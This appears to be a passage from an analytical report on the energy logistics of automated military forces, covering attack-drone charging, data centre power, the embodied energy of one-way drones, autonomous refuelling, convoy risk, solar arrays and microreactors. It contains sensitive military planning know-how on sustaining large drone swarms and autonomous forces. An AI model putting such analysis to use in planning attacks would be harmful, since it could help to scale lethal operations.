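But that fuel estimate is for a few large generators working at full load. If each team flew ten to twelve drones a day, the fleet would need 8,300 to 10,000 teams. At the Army study's 20 to 30 litres per team, they would burn 170,000 to 300,000 litres of petrol a day. The force would have to deliver thirty to fifty times as much fuel for the same number of flights. For small drones, then, spreading out to avoid attack takes much more fuel than flying.

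The force's power demand can also rise above the average. Charging every battery within six hours would take 3.3 megawatts throughout that time, and enough chargers to deliver it. A commander planning a mass attack at dawn might care more about this than about the daily total.

Ukraine was launching about 1,000 medium- and long-range drones a day in April 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Military Offers Lessons Learned to NATO Part Three* (2026). If each burned 60 kilograms of petrol, like the Shahed in the estimate above, they would need 60 tonnes a day, or about 80,000 litres. Many of Ukraine's drones are smaller, so this estimate is probably too high. Even so, a thousand such aircraft could use far more fuel than it takes to charge a hundred thousand quadcopter attack drones efficiently.

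### Chips on board and AI data centres

The largest AI data centres use far more electricity than drones or robots. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing, estimated that Colossus 2 was the largest, at about 946 megawatts. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first at about 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2 second, still at about 946.

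The 100,000-drone fleet needs 20 megawatt-hours of energy a day. At full capacity, New Carlisle's computers would use that much in about 70 seconds, and Colossus 2 would use it in about 76 seconds. Each centre would draw more than a thousand times the fleet's average power.

Epoch's figures are capacities, so the actual draw can be lower, and about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures also exclude cooling, which Epoch accounts for by multiplying by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. With cooling included, New Carlisle would draw about 1,240 megawatts at full capacity and Colossus 2 about 1,320. The drones would still draw far less power than the data centre after any of these adjustments.

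But a drone doesn't need a data centre to recognise a truck. Companies are building these sites to train and run frontier models, the most capable general AI systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that the largest training run could use the equivalent of 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips within two years if current trends continue. It puts Colossus 2 at the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s. An automated force could do its training before a war and copy the finished software to every machine.

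Running a small vision model takes very little energy. A computer drawing 15 watts on an attack drone would use 5 watt-hours in a 20-minute flight, about 3% of the battery. On a Mavic, which uses less power to fly, the same computer would cut the maximum flight time from 45 minutes to about 39, a noticeable but acceptable loss. OSW lists poor camera images and immature algorithms as the obstacles to autonomous targeting in Ukraine, and doesn't mention a shortage of power for the computer.

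Planning for a whole force might need a larger model, but it still wouldn't need a gigawatt of power. A server with eight high-end AI chips draws around 10 kilowatts. Ten such servers with cooling would need about 120 kilowatts, which two of the 60-kilowatt army generators could supply by burning about 800 litres of diesel a day. How good a plan those servers could produce depends on how capable models of that size become.

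A force would need a frontier data centre in wartime if it had to keep training new frontier models to stay ahead of its enemy, or if it ran more large models at once than field servers could hold. A military built around Cotra's self-sufficient AI would probably need one because its AI systems would run in data centres. Losing a data centre might mean losing much of the force's ability to plan and design. A swarm of attack drones with finished software on board could keep fighting even if its side lost every data centre, until it ran out of drones or charged batteries.

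The power demand of the largest data centers is also still growing. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The biggest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

### The energy spent in making the machines

Building a drone that flies only once takes far more energy than flying it. Embodied energy is the energy used to make something, from mining the raw materials to final assembly. Estimates vary with the factory and with which production steps analysts include, so the numbers below are round assumptions that could easily be off by half.

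Making a lithium-ion battery takes perhaps 300 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour it can store, including the energy used to produce its materials. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 14 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and mining, refining and losses at the power station might raise the total to 60. Making a kilogram of explosives might take 20 kilowatt-hours, but that figure is close to a guess. Most military explosives require nitric acid, which factories make from ammonia, and making a kilogram of ammonia takes about 10 kilowatt-hours.

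An attack drone might contain the usual 0.178 kilowatt-hour battery, half a kilogram of aluminium and 1.5 kilograms of explosive. Producing the battery takes 53 kilowatt-hours, and producing the aluminium and the explosive takes 30 each. The total is roughly 110 kilowatt-hours, not counting the electronics or the carbon-fibre frame. That is about 550 times the 0.2 kilowatt-hours needed to charge the drone for flight.

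If all 100,000 drones in the example flew one way, replacing them would take about 11,000 megawatt-hours a day, an average of roughly 460 megawatts. That is nearly half the capacity of Colossus 2 and comparable to the output of a fair-sized power station, whereas flying the drones takes less than a megawatt. Ukraine's expected 2025 production of 4.5 million drones would require an average of about 57 megawatts if every one were an attack drone of this kind.

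Reuse quickly reduces the manufacturing energy per flight. Making a Mavic battery takes about 23 kilowatt-hours. Over 200 flights, that is 0.12 kilowatt-hours per flight, slightly more than the 0.086 it takes to recharge. Heavy aircraft, unlike attack drones, use more energy in flight than in manufacture. The Reaper weighs 2,223 kilograms empty, and making that much aluminium would take about 130 megawatt-hours, the energy in six loads of fuel. The Reaper isn't all aluminium, but by this estimate its fuel would exceed the energy used to make its metal after a few weeks of regular flying.

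Armies can also build equipment years before a war, or import it or its parts, so that manufacturing doesn't draw on their own wartime energy supply. Ukraine relies on China for many of its lithium-ion batteries, electric motors and carbon fibre, OSW reports. Part of the energy used to make a Ukrainian drone therefore came from Chinese power stations, which Russia isn't bombing. An automated force with a stockpile of drones could ignore manufacturing energy until the stockpile ran out. If it wanted to rebuild itself without outside suppliers, manufacturing could become its largest energy demand after computing.

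### Whether removing soldiers saves energy

Soldiers use energy for warmth, cooked food, light and clean water as well as for fighting. If each person in a company of 100 needs 20 litres of water a day, a truck has to bring two tonnes daily. A truck that burns 40 litres of diesel per 100 kilometres uses 24 litres on a 60-kilometre round trip. Generating the company's 20 to 30 kilowatt-hours of electricity would take only 8 to 13 litres in the small army generator. An automated company would not need the water delivery.

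Soldiers also carry electronics. Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, told Defense One (2026) that his soldiers' wearable network equipment and night-vision goggles all need recharging, and that power generation becomes a bigger problem as the Army fields more technology. A robot replacing a soldier would need a night camera instead of goggles, but it could power the camera from its existing battery.

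The largest saving might come from reducing armour. An Abrams weighs well over 60 tonnes, largely to protect four people and the gun they operate. A designer who doesn't have to protect a crew can accept losing some vehicles, and so can make them lighter and build more of them. Drones are already designed this way, and the 20 megawatt-hours in one tank's fuel could charge an enormous number of them. A swarm of quadcopters can destroy a tank, but it can't drive through a wall or hold a crossroads for a week. An automated force that uses heavy guns or has to move tonnes of ammunition still needs heavy engines.

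Frequent failures raise energy demand because a force needs more machines to get the same results. OSW reports that 60 to 80% of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets. Each successful strike therefore takes between 0.5 and 1 kilowatt-hour of charging and, on the assumptions above, roughly 275 to 550 kilowatt-hours of embodied energy. Better guidance would lower both figures.

Jammers run for long periods, whether or not a drone is in the air. A 500-watt jammer running around the clock uses 12 kilowatt-hours a day, enough to charge 60 attack drones. Russia has deployed thousands of jamming systems along the front, according to OSW. If 5,000 of them ran at that rate, they would use 60 megawatt-hours a day, three times as much electricity as the 100,000-drone fleet. A force of remote-controlled machines would also need power for its radio links, while drones that navigate by themselves could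 operate with fewer links.

Some heating would still be needed. Batteries that can't charge below 5 °C need a warm place to charge in a Ukrainian winter, though heating a box takes much less energy than heating a dugout.

How much energy automation saves or adds therefore depends mostly on what replaces the soldiers. A force that replaced tanks and infantry with small drones would probably use much less energy at the front and more in factories. A force that kept its tanks, aircraft and trucks and only removed the crews would save the energy spent on their food, water and heating, but its engines would burn nearly as much fuel as before. If either force also ran a data centre for frontier AI, that one site could use more energy than the force had saved.

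Better records would reduce the uncertainty. According to the U.S. Army's guidance on battlefield energy, the Army's sustainment planning software shows little about electric power, and planners treat power as an afterthought. An army can usually find out how much diesel it issued to a unit last month, but it is much harder to find out how much of that diesel charged drones, warmed soldiers or ran an idling generator.

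## Charging and refuelling in the field without people

An attack-drone team needs only 2 to 3 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, but someone has to charge ten or twelve separate batteries. People do nearly all of this charging by hand. They also do most of the work of moving liquid fuel, although trucks and tanker aircraft have come closer to operating without people.

### The battery cycle

After each flight of a reusable drone, someone recovers the drone, removes and inspects its battery pack, charges the pack, balances its cells, stores it and fits it into a drone again. *Design and Validation of a Wireless Drone Docking Station* (2023) notes that people usually replace drone batteries by hand. Armies also rely on people for this work. A 2026 notice from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, quoted in TWZ's *Hunt For Container Launchers Packed With Drones Kicked Off By Pentagon*,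 states that current methods "rely on direct human interaction to launch, recover, and refit each system".

Recovering a drone is harder for an automated station than charging it, because the drone has to land in almost exactly the right place, whereas a soldier can walk over and pick it up. The station in *Enabling Continuous Operations for UAVs with an Autonomous Service Network Infrastructure* (2020) brought drones down within 10 centimetres of a beacon, which was still too inaccurate for its swapping mechanism. Its builders added two sloped arms that push the drone into position after it lands.

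*Long-Duration Fully Autonomous Operation of Rotorcraft Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) describes a drone that lands on a pad to recharge, so its battery doesn't have to be swapped. In an outdoor test, the drone made 22 flights over four hours with no human help. The test was designed to include as many precise landings as possible, because landing was the hardest part outside the laboratory. It therefore shows little about how much useful flying such a drone could do in a day. The drone also navigated partly by GPS, which both sides jam in Ukraine.

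Swapping a drone's battery is quick once the drone is in position. *UAVs as Mobile Infrastructure* (2018) describes a prototype that did it within 60 seconds. A later review, *Drone Delivery Systems and Energy Management* (2022), reports that better landing guidance cut the time to less than 10 seconds, but that researchers had not yet fully tested the benefits on long missions.

Reliability matters more than speed here. *Battery-Swapping Multi-Agent System for Sustained Operation of Large Planetary Fleets* (2024) tested a hub robot that swaps batteries for small rovers. The robot completed 50 swaps in a row on flat ground in a laboratory, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6% at 95% confidence. On side slopes of 10° and 13°, the battery's guide pins slipped and the swap failed. The designers expect a smaller gap between the two robots to fix this. A military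 position is likely to have mud and ice as well as slopes.

The need to inspect battery packs is easy to overlook because a person can do it in a few seconds. A chip in the pack can measure voltage and temperature, and a charger can detect a weak cell, but a crushed corner may not affect any of these readings until the pack catches fire. A machine would need a camera and some way to assess swelling, dents and dirty contacts.

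Charging and balancing are already automatic, so a person only has to plug the pack in and come back later. The common attack-drone pack has six groups of cells in series, so the same current passes through all of them. If one group fills before the others, the charger has to stop or it will overcharge that group. To prevent this, it drains a little energy from the fuller groups to keep all six evenly charged.

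Lithium packs need careful storage because a fire in one can spread to its neighbours. They also age faster when stored fully charged, so operators often store them about half charged and top them up shortly before use, which adds a round of handling.

Charging a drone on a pad removes most of this handling but requires more drones. If a drone flies for 40 minutes and charges for 90, each cycle lasts 130 minutes, so keeping one in the air at all times takes four drones. With swapping, one drone and a few spare packs can do most of that work, although the area goes unwatched while the drone returns for a new battery. An army with soldiers to spare will probably swap packs, since batteries cost less than drones. An automated force might do better to buy extra drones than to build a robot to handle the batteries.

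The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for containers that store, launch, recover and refit drones with minimal human involvement, according to McNabb's *New DIU Project Targets Scalable, Containerized Drone Launch and Recovery Systems* (2026). DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency, asked for ideas on containers that could also recharge or refuel drones, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Explores Autonomous Drone Containers to Enable Persistent Swarm Warfare*. Trevithick's *Drone Swarms Packed Into Unassuming Containers Sought By DARPA* reports that the intended scale is up to 500 drones at once.

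If each of the 500 needed 0.2 kilowatt-hours, as an attack drone does, recharging them all within an hour would take 100 kilowatts, a manageable amount that two of the army's 60-kilowatt generators could supply. But both agencies were asking for proposals, which suggests the military did not yet have what they requested.

### Charging hubs and the 2024 Pacific exercise

Frontline units often charge drone battery packs at small hubs. Ukrinform's *Ukraine develops frontline power modules designed for extreme conditions* describes one called STRUMKO, which charges six to eight packs at a time from its own large battery. The manufacturer says the large battery can fill 15 to 30 packs on a full charge, and built-in heating keeps the system working at −20 °C.

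A company hub that filled 15 to 30 packs a day would deliver 3 to 6 kilowatt-hours and support one to three attack-drone teams. It would charge the packs in two to five batches, so someone would have to unplug one set and plug in the next a few times a day, which might take less than an hour in total. A robot that failed in 6% of swaps would get stuck nearly twice a day if it handled 30 packs, and somebody or something would have to free it each time.

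There are also many charging hubs. UNITED24's *Thanks to Your Support, the Achilles Unit Has Received 120 Charging Hubs* (2026) records the purchase of 120 for a single Ukrainian drone unit. Replacing the person at each hub could take 120 robots, most of them idle for most of the day.

The alternative is to charge batteries in the rear and send them forward. An American brigade tried this in a 2024 Pacific exercise. According to the U.S. Army's guidance on battlefield energy, small teams ran radios, drones and other electronics for 56 to 96 hours on one energy storage module, a large portable battery, with no generator or vehicle. Headquarters sections sent charged modules to forward teams and took back the spent ones.

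The Army's account doesn't give the module's capacity, but the supply plan in the same paper uses a model called the ESM 2000, whose name suggests 2,000 watt-hours. If the teams had that model, they drew an average of only 21 to 36 watts, enough for radios and an occasional small-drone battery. An attack-drone team would empty the same module in about a day. This is consistent with the Army's plan, which calls for exchanging a module every two or three days at a squad's observation post and every day at a drone launch point.

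Under the plan, a "sustainment drone" could make that daily swap. But in the exercise, soldiers connected the equipment. They needed little instruction because the parts were modular and colour-coded. Simple connectors might help a robot too, but someone would have to test that.

Flying batteries to the front is also inefficient. A 2-kilowatt-hour module weighs about 10 kilograms at 200 watt-hours per kilogram. *Analysis of the Military Last-Mile Logistic Support Concept Using Uncrewed Systems* (Škvařil and Vábek, 2026) lists Ukraine's Vampire drone with a payload of 15 kilograms and an estimated take-off weight of 40 kilograms, so it would weigh about 35 kilograms carrying the module. If it needs as much power per kilogram as a hovering Mavic, it draws 4.7 kilowatts. At 50 kilometres an hour, flying 10 kilometres out and returning with the empty module would take 24 minutes and use 1.9 kilowatt-hours,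 about as much energy as the flight delivered.

Ten kilograms of petrol, by contrast, would give about 21 kilowatt-hours through a small Honda generator at its rated output, and the drone would fly home empty. Delivering fuel by air therefore provides roughly ten times as much electricity per flight. But an automated force needs something at the delivery point to pour the petrol and look after the engine.

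A unit can avoid both kinds of delivery for a while if it charges from vehicles it already has. Defense One's *Could the Army's light squad vehicle power battlefield drones?* (2026) reports that a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division fitted inverters to its squad vehicles, so each squad could generate power without towing a generator. The vehicles still needed fuel, and the brigade's commander still wanted hybrid generators of up to 10 kilowatts.

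### From the depot to the vehicle's tank

Fewer people handle liquid fuel than batteries for each kilowatt-hour supplied. At the depot, a crew still has to connect a hose to a tanker truck, earth the truck so that static electricity can't ignite the vapour, check the fuel for water and dirt, and pump it in. Crews repeat much of this work each time the fuel moves to a smaller truck, and again when they fill the vehicle.

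*Sustain the Mission Project* (Eady, Siegel and colleagues, 2009), a study for the U.S. Army, gives the Army's planning scenario for a brigade of 3,972 soldiers in Iraq. The brigade uses 6,850 gallons of fuel a day, and 92 soldiers support its fuel supply. A typical convoy has 16 fuel trucks, each carrying a gunman, and four gun trucks, each carrying four soldiers. Two attack helicopters escort it for part of the way. Assuming one driver per fuel truck, the convoy has 48 people on the ground, 32 of them there to protect it. Driverless trucks would therefore remove only a third of the people on the ground, unless the army also left the cargo unguarded or had machines to guard it.

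Driving is the most developed part of the automation. In January 2014 the U.S. Army and Lockheed Martin demonstrated a driverless convoy at Fort Hood, Texas, on a course with junctions, pedestrians and oncoming traffic, but no ambushes. Later Army work has concentrated on a simpler arrangement, in which driverless trucks follow a lead truck whose driver chooses the route and deals with anything unexpected. People still load the trucks, transfer the fuel and recover any vehicle that breaks down.

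Robotic refuelling of ground vehicles has progressed furthest at mines, where companies have tried robots that fill large haul trucks. Mines suit these robots because the truck stops in a fixed bay, every truck in the fleet can have the same fuel port, and a technician is nearby. A tank parked at an angle in a wet field is much harder for a robot to refuel. An army could make the job easier by fitting one standard, self-sealing port to all its vehicles, and it would have to do this before any robot could serve a mixed fleet.

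At sea, DARPA's NOMARS programme, which develops ships with no provision for a crew, reportedly tested a refuelling system in 2024 that needs nobody on the receiving ship. That would remove people only from the receiving ship. The supplying ship still has to hold its position close alongside, send the hose across and fill its own tanks in port.

### The MQ-25 tanker drone

The clearest trials of autonomous refuelling have been in the air. Boeing is developing the MQ-25 Stingray, a tanker drone, for American aircraft carriers. Forces News' *MQ-25 Stingray* reports that in June 2021 a prototype became the first uncrewed aircraft to refuel another aircraft, an F/A-18 fighter.

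Boeing (2026) announced in April 2026 that the first operational MQ-25A had flown for two hours. It taxied, took off, followed a planned route and landed by itself, while pilots on the ground sent it commands and monitored it. Báo Mới's *UAV MQ-25 Mỹ lần đầu cất cánh* reports that the programme received approval for low-rate production in May. Satam (2026), in *Boeing Moves Second MQ-25A Stingray Airframe to Illinois for Final Assembly*, reports that in October the Navy controlled the aircraft for the first time from a station aboard the carrier USS Ronald Reagan. The ship was thousands of miles away, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Ship Operates Boeing MQ-25 From Afar In New Test*. As of November, carrier tests had yet to take place.

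The 2021 flight automated only the tanker's part of the job, which was to fly steadily and pump fuel. The Navy's tankers trail a hose with a basket on the end, and the pilot of the receiving aircraft flies a probe into the basket. The fighter's human pilot made this connection, which is the delicate part. An automated force would also need a receiving aircraft that can make the connection without a pilot, and machines on deck to fill the tanker before take-off.

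### The fuel a convoy burns

Fuel trucks burn part of what they deliver. For a convoy of N vehicles, n of which are tankers holding C gallons each, the share of the load that it burns is

share burned = (N × 2d / e) / (n × C)

where d is the one-way distance in miles and e is the number of miles that a vehicle drives on a gallon. The factor of two covers the return trip. The table uses the Army's convoy of 16 tankers and four gun trucks, and assumes 5 miles per gallon on roads and 2 on rough ground.

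| One-way distance (miles) | 8,000-gallon tankers on roads | 2,500-gallon tankers on roads | 2,500-gallon tankers on rough ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.3% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 250 | 1.6% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 500 | 3.1% | 10% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 20% | 50% |

The fuel needed to deliver each litre depends on both the distance and the size of the truck. Armies therefore carry fuel as far forward as they can in large tankers, pipelines or trains, and use small trucks only near the front. A force that splits its fuel among many small robots to avoid attack uses more fuel to deliver the same amount.

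The scenario in Eady and colleagues' study has four legs, which total 550 miles from Kuwait to the consuming unit, or 1,100 miles round trip.

| Leg | Round trip (miles) | Tanker size (gallons) | Share burned by trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait to first depot | 450 | 8,000 | 1.4% |
| First depot to support command | 500 | 5,000 | 2.5% |
| Support command to brigade | 100 | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| Brigade to unit | 50 | 2,500 | 0.5% |

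Multiplying the shares of fuel left after each leg gives 95.2% delivered and 4.8% burned by the vehicles. Helicopters escort the convoy, which travels at 35 miles an hour, for 20% of the first leg and 40% of the others. If each helicopter burns 150 gallons an hour, the total share of fuel burned rises to 8.3%.

Over distances like these, the number of trucks limits delivery more than the fuel they burn. Suppose a force needs 100,000 gallons a day at a point 500 miles from its depot. If crews drive 10 hours a day at 35 miles an hour, a round trip takes almost three days and the force needs about 36 large tankers. If the depot is 50 miles away, the force needs about four.

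A driverless truck running day and night could finish the 1,000-mile round trip in under 29 hours, so 15 tankers would do the work of 36. This advantage is large, though loading, breakdowns and maintenance would reduce it.

### How dangerous fuel convoys were in Iraq and Afghanistan

A widely repeated estimate by Eady and colleagues is that the U.S. Army suffered one casualty for every 24 fuel convoys in Afghanistan in fiscal year 2007, and one for every 38.5 in Iraq. Casualties here include soldiers and civilians who were killed or wounded, so these aren't death rates.

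The Army's lessons-learned centre counted 263 casualties on resupply convoys in Iraq that year and 75 in Afghanistan. Army headquarters estimated that fuel made up half of the convoys' load by volume, so the study attributed half of the casualties to fuel, or 132 in Iraq and 38 in Afghanistan. That share is plausible, since CNAS (2009) reported that two-thirds of convoys in Iraq carried fuel or water, close to the 70% that Army headquarters estimated for the two together. This comparison doesn't show whether fuel trucks were in as much danger per gallon as trucks carrying ammunition or food.

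Nobody had recorded the number of convoys, so the study estimated it by dividing the fuel the Army bought, 502 million gallons in Iraq and 88 million in Afghanistan, by an average convoy capacity of 97,818 gallons. This gives 5,133 convoys for Iraq and 897 for Afghanistan. Afghanistan had no planning scenario, so the study used the convoy size for Iraq in both countries.

The average capacity of 97,818 gallons exactly matches the average for the four legs weighted by mileage, so each "convoy" in the estimate represents a whole 1,100-mile chain of deliveries rather than a single trip. If each leg counts as a separate convoy, and all the fuel went the full distance, there were about 29,000 convoys in Iraq and one casualty for every 220. Much of the fuel probably stopped at large bases on the way, so the casualty rate for a single trip was most likely between 1 in 38.5 and 1 in 220.

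The study then applied the higher rate to each leg separately to estimate how many casualties the Army could avoid by using less fuel. Its results imply about 70 fuel-convoy casualties a year for 20 brigades in Iraq. That is more than half of the country's total of 132, though 20 such brigades would have used only about 9% of the fuel. Unless their convoys were far more dangerous than average, the estimate of avoidable casualties looks several times too high.

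The danger also changed a lot from year to year. Resupply casualties of all kinds fell from 994 in 2004 to 263 in 2007 in Iraq, but rose from 11 to 75 in Afghanistan. By the Army's count, resupply accounted for roughly a tenth of all its casualties. But we can infer little from the 2007 rates about a war in which the enemy has thousands of attack drones.

### What changes when nobody is on board

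An attack on a driverless convoy causes no casualties among drivers, but it destroys as much fuel as an attack on a crewed one. One large tanker holds 8,000 gallons, more than the brigade in the Army's scenario uses in a day. If an enemy destroyed 2% of the loaded tankers on each of the four legs, nearly 8% of the fuel would never arrive. That is more than the trucks burn delivering it. The force would also lose the trucks, each of which would last about 50 loaded trips on average.

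Commanders would probably accept losing more fuel trucks if the trucks had no crews. They could send trucks down roads too dangerous for people, send them one at a time, or send more than they need and expect to lose some. The limit would then be how quickly factories and refineries could replace the lost trucks and fuel.

Besides driving, crews change tyres, tow each other out of ditches and put out small fires. An enemy can easily halt a driverless truck that stops for obstacles by putting something in the road. Without guards, the truck may also be easy to rob.

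Uncrewed supply vehicles are becoming more attractive because crewed convoys are becoming more dangerous. Škvařil and Vábek argue that constant surveillance and precise attacks make it increasingly untenable to supply forces from large hubs using long ground convoys. Serowik and Szulczyk describe fuel convoys in Ukraine as high-value targets for artillery and drones. The Jamestown Foundation reports that the number of drones over the Ukrainian front is forcing armies to use ground robots for logistics.

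Cargo drones can avoid the roads, but they carry too little to supply heavy forces. The brigade's daily 6,850 gallons of fuel weigh about 22 tonnes. The Malloy T-150, one of the drones that Škvařil and Vábek compare, lifts 68 kilograms, so supplying the brigade would take about 320 deliveries a day even if the containers weighed nothing. The larger Windracers Ultra carries 200 kilograms and would need 110.

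Small drone units, by contrast, could get their fuel by air. A Ukrainian drone team reportedly burns 20 to 30 litres of petrol a day, which weighs 15 to 22 kilograms. The Postman can lift 75 kilograms, so one flight could carry a day's fuel for three to five teams. Air delivery could remove the need for a driver and a road, but someone would still have to spend a few minutes unhooking the can and filling the generator.

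### One-way weapons

Much of this may seem irrelevant to weapons that never come back. A drone that hits its target needs no recovery, battery swap or second charge. A long-range one-way drone needs only one tank of fuel, which a crew can pump in at a well-equipped base far from the front.

This objection is right about the weapons themselves, and an automated force would have good reason to prefer them. It could charge them at the factory. Lithium-ion packs lose charge slowly, so a drone that left the factory fully charged could still fly weeks or months later, though its battery would age somewhat. Designers could also use non-rechargeable batteries that keep for years, if they could find ones that deliver enough power for a fast drone. With either choice, the launch site would not need a charger.

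But one-way weapons depend on other machines that have to keep working, and these need repeated charging or refuelling. They find the targets, relay the radio signal if a person or a central computer is directing the attack, bring up new drones, jam the enemy's drones and run the command post.

Keeping one small scouting quadcopter over a stretch of front around the clock takes 36 flights of 40 minutes a day, each with a freshly charged pack. A hub that charges 15 to 30 packs a day cannot supply that many. Over a month, the quadcopter needs about 1,100 charges, while a Ukrainian brigade uses several hundred FPV drones. Reusable machines could therefore account for most of the charging at the front, even where most weapons are used only once.

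A force could recharge less often by using winged scouts, which fly longer, or drones powered through a cable. It could also fit a new disposable battery for every flight, but it would still need a machine to do this. Making a Mavic battery takes about 23 kilowatt-hours, so running one continuous observation post this way would use more than 800 kilowatt-hours of manufacturing energy a day to avoid about 3 kilowatt-hours of charging.

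## Generating power at forward positions

Forward generation means making electricity at or near where a force uses it. A frontline company needs 20 to 30 kilowatt-hours a day, and nearly all of that comes from engines burning diesel or petrol. Solar panels can replace some of the fuel. The U.S. government is also paying companies to develop both small nuclear reactors and lasers that send power through the air.

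The table compares the four sources. The generator and solar figures assume a company that uses 25 kilowatt-hours a day.

| | Diesel generator | Solar panels and batteries | Microreactor | Laser beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5 kilowatts | 25 kilowatt-hours a day in December, from 250 panels | 0.1 to 20 megawatts | 0.8 kilowatts in a 30-second test |
| Weight | About 0.5 tonnes with a battery, plus 9 kg of diesel a day | About 1.9 tonnes | A truckload or more | No field version yet |
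| What gives it away | Exhaust heat and noise | A large area of glass | Waste heat, often megawatts of it | Laser light and a hot transmitter |
| Time between deliveries | Days to months, depending on the tank | None needed, except backup fuel | 18 months to 8 years | None at the receiver |
| Work to operate | Filling the tank | Clearing snow and mud | Monitoring and guarding | Aiming the beam |
| Work to maintain | Changing oil and filters, engine repairs | Replacing panels and batteries | Servicing turbines and controls, refuelling | Cleaning mirrors, repairing lasers |
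| Needed to rebuild | Engine factory | Solar-cell and battery factories | Reactor factory and uranium enrichment | Laser and solar-cell factories |

### Leaving a diesel generator alone

The army's small generator delivers 5 kilowatts, but a unit that uses 25 kilowatt-hours a day draws only about 1 kilowatt on average. Running the engine around the clock at a fifth of its rating wastes fuel. With a battery to store the energy, the generator can run at full output for five hours, burn about 10 litres of fuel and stop. The unit can choose when to run it, and it gives off heat and noise for five hours a day instead of 24.

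A simple controller can start the engine when the battery runs low and stop it when the battery is full. A 200-litre drum of fuel would then last 19 days, and a 1,000-litre tank would last 96. The engine would run for 480 hours in those 96 days, but small diesels typically need an oil change every 250 to 300 hours. With the tank, oil would therefore limit unattended running to seven to nine weeks. Telecom companies fit larger oil tanks to generators at remote masts to extend this interval, and an army could do the same.

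Repairs are harder to automate. Fixing a blocked injector or a leaking hose takes a mechanic with tools, and a robot that could do the same work in a muddy dugout would be very hard to build. A force could instead keep a spare generator at each position and replace the broken one whole. It would then only have to deliver a new spare, but the generator weighs around 400 kilograms, which is too heavy for the cargo drones that could bring its fuel.

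### Sizing a solar array for a Ukrainian winter

Solar panels burn no fuel and have no moving parts, so they need less human work than any engine. In Ukraine, the difficulty is winter. Serowik and Szulczyk estimate that a 100-watt panel yields 300 to 500 watt-hours a day, so 50 to 84 panels would power a company.

That estimate fits summer conditions in Ukraine. A 100-watt panel produces its rated power when sunlight reaches 1,000 watts per square metre, so one kilowatt-hour of sunlight per square metre gives 100 watt-hours before losses. NASA's long-term satellite data show that flat ground in Kyiv receives an average of about 5.2 kilowatt-hours of sunlight per square metre a day in June and 0.9 in December. If dirt, wiring and charging lose a fifth of the energy, a panel laid flat yields about 420 watt-hours a day in June and 70 in December. Tilting it steeply to the south might raise the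 December figure to 100.

The next table shows how the array grows, assuming that each panel covers half a square metre and weighs 6 kilograms.

| Assumption | Watt-hours per panel per day | Panels for 25 kWh | Panel area (m²) | Panel weight (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army study, high | 500 | 50 | 25 | 0.3 |
| Army study, low | 300 | 84 | 42 | 0.5 |
| December, tilted | 100 | 250 | 125 | 1.5 |
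| December, flat | 70 | about 360 | 180 | 2.2 |

The tilted array also needs space between its rows so that they don't shade each other. At noon in late December the sun is only 16 degrees above the horizon in Kyiv, so a row one metre high casts a shadow 3.4 metres long. With gaps that wide, 250 panels take up more than 400 square metres, about the area of a basketball court. Panels laid flat need less ground, but snow covers them.

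Monthly averages also obscure weeks with little sunlight. A battery that stores three days' supply, or 75 kilowatt-hours, would weigh about 375 kilograms. If sunlight falls to half its usual level for a week, the company uses 12.5 kilowatt-hours a day more than the panels supply, and the battery is empty after six days. An array sized for average sunlight then has little surplus to recharge it. Most units would keep a small generator for such weeks, so they would still have to store fuel and maintain an engine.

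Solar saves weight only if the position is held long enough. The December array and its battery weigh about 1.9 tonnes. The diesel generator and its smaller battery weigh half a tonne, but the generator also needs 9 kilograms of fuel a day. The diesel option becomes heavier after about five months, when winter is over. With the Army study's yields, the same calculation gives three to six weeks. A planner who relied on those yields would move to solar far too early in the autumn.

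Solar power is better suited to a single drone team, which uses a tenth as much electricity. About 25 panels would meet its needs on an average December day.

Solar panels make no noise and little heat, but they have to face the open sky, and a scouting quadcopter would easily spot an array the size of a basketball court. However, an array fails gradually. Fragments that would stop a generator might break 20 of 250 panels and leave the rest working, if the unit has wired them in separate groups.

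The U.S. Army used solar arrays alongside its storage modules in the 2024 Pacific exercise. The exercise provided useful experience in wiring and handling the equipment, but the arrays' output there is a poor guide to what they would produce in Kharkiv in December, when there is less sunlight.

### How a microreactor works

A microreactor is a factory-built nuclear reactor, usually of 20 megawatts or less. Splitting uranium atoms heats the core, a fluid carries the heat away, and a turbine or similar engine turns part of it into electricity. Designers use helium, nitrogen or liquid metal as the fluid. Some use heat pipes, which are sealed tubes where sodium boils at the hot end and condenses at the cool end.

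Most of the American designs use TRISO fuel, which consists of tiny uranium kernels inside layers of carbon and ceramic. The layers hold in the radioactive products of fission even at very high temperatures. The uranium is high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5 and 20% uranium-235, the isotope that fissions readily. Fuel for ordinary nuclear power stations contains less than 5%. The higher enrichment lets a microreactor fit years of fuel into a much smaller core.

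Two effects allow such a reactor to survive a failure without help. The first is that the chain reaction slows as the core heats up, so the power falls without operator action. The fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay, at about 6% of full power at first and about half a percent after a day. In a reactor that makes one megawatt of electricity from three megawatts of heat, that is roughly 200 kilowatts falling to 15. The second effect is that a small core has a large surface area for its volume, so this heat can escape through the walls without pumps.

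For this reason, Jeff Waksman, the Army's principal deputy assistant secretary for installations, energy and environment, calls the new reactors "inherently safe" in POWER's *U.S. Army Mobilizes $2.2B Janus Program*. But *Army Reactor Program Regulatory Bases Supporting Army Regulation 50–7* (McDowell, Cabe and colleagues, 2025), a report on the Army's draft reactor rule, warns that reactors need active cooling and that losing it in combat could overheat the core and damage the fuel.

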